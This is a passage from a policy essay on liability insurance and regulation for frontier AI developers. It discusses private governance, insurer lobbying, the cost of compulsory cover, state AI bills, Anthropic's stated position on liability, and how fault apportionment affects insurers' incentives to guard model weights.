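Another worry is that legislators will see insurers setting rules and decide they don't need to set their own. Allen admits some discomfort with leaving public safety to firms that answer only for their own losses. He replies that detailed federal statutes have often been politically impossible or out of date by the time they passed, and that cyber insurers were setting security requirements while Congress passed only narrow laws. Cyber insurance only partly supports his case, because it seems to have had little effect on security.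 The nuclear industry is a better response to the worry, because insurers and peer reviewers there worked alongside a powerful federal regulator.

The danger is greater when the private rules replace liability as well. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that developers could opt in to certification by private bodies that the government authorises, and in return be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. A liability insurer would then face fewer claims and have less reason to inspect developers. Lawsuits over stolen weights might survive because a thief is not a customer, but that would depend on how a court read the protection.

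Insurers may also lobby to limit what they have to pay. In 1975 California capped damages for pain and suffering in medical malpractice cases at $250,000, with strong support from doctors and their insurers. A mutual of AI developers would share both groups' interest in limiting liability. An insurer run for profit has less reason to support such limits, because it sells less cover when liability falls, but a mutual exists to serve its members and would lose little by shrinking. Congress dealt with this problem for nuclear power by settling liability and insurance in one statute. The industry got a cap on its liability as part of that bargain, but the cap now applies only above $16 billion.

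The largest laboratories can say that they don't need any of this. Anthropic paid its copyright settlement largely out of its own money, and a company that can pay its debts in theory already has the right incentives. Compulsory cover of $2 billion, priced at 6% to 10% of the limit, would cost it $120 million to $200 million a year, against perhaps $40 million of expected claims. That is still no more than about two days of Anthropic's revenue in early 2026. In return, the company would get an independent inspector, which a company racing its rivals is poorly placed to supply for itself. The argument for making the largest laboratories insure therefore rests on the need for supervision, which a regulator with its own inspectors could also provide.

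### Laws, bills and Anthropic's position on liability

Legislators have so far shown more interest in disclosure than in insurance. Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's similar RAISE Act requires a developer to be insured. Schwarcz and Wolff note that SB 53 deliberately leaves liability aside and caps penalties at $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares bills up to June 2026, finds that the strictest state bills failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. The compulsory cover that Trout, Weil and Stetler want would be among the stricter ideas, though it has precedents in narrower fields. California, for example, makes companies that test driverless cars show they can pay $5 million in damages.

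In June 2026, Anthropic proposed in its Advanced AI Framework that obeying a federal safety law should give a company no immunity and no presumption in its favour under state law (Anthropic, 2026). In October, *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (Ghaffary, 2026) reported that Anthropic had presented its own draft bill. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said that the draft preserved the role of state common law on liability. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his statement and criticises it on other grounds.

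Amodei restated the position in November. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which he opposes any weakening of existing liability and says that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company. He says companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that "responsibility should be apportioned based on fault". He also thinks liability can't ensure safety without regulation, and Mowshowitz agrees. None of Amodei's five proposed principles for legislation would require companies to buy insurance. The trade journalist Matthew Sellers suggested that the liability position may matter most to insurers (*Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*, 2026).

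Whether a developer is liable for all the harm or only its share matters a good deal for weights, because when a thief does the damage, most of the fault is the thief's. Suppose criminals use a stolen model to cause $2 billion of harm, and a court assigns the developer 10% of the blame for guarding it carelessly. The developer owes $200 million. If the yearly chance of such a theft is 2%, its insurer expects to pay $4 million a year. A control that halves the chance would save the insurer $2 million a year but cost $4 million. Under a rule like the nuclear one, where the company pays the victims in full whoever was to blame, the same control would save $20 million a year.
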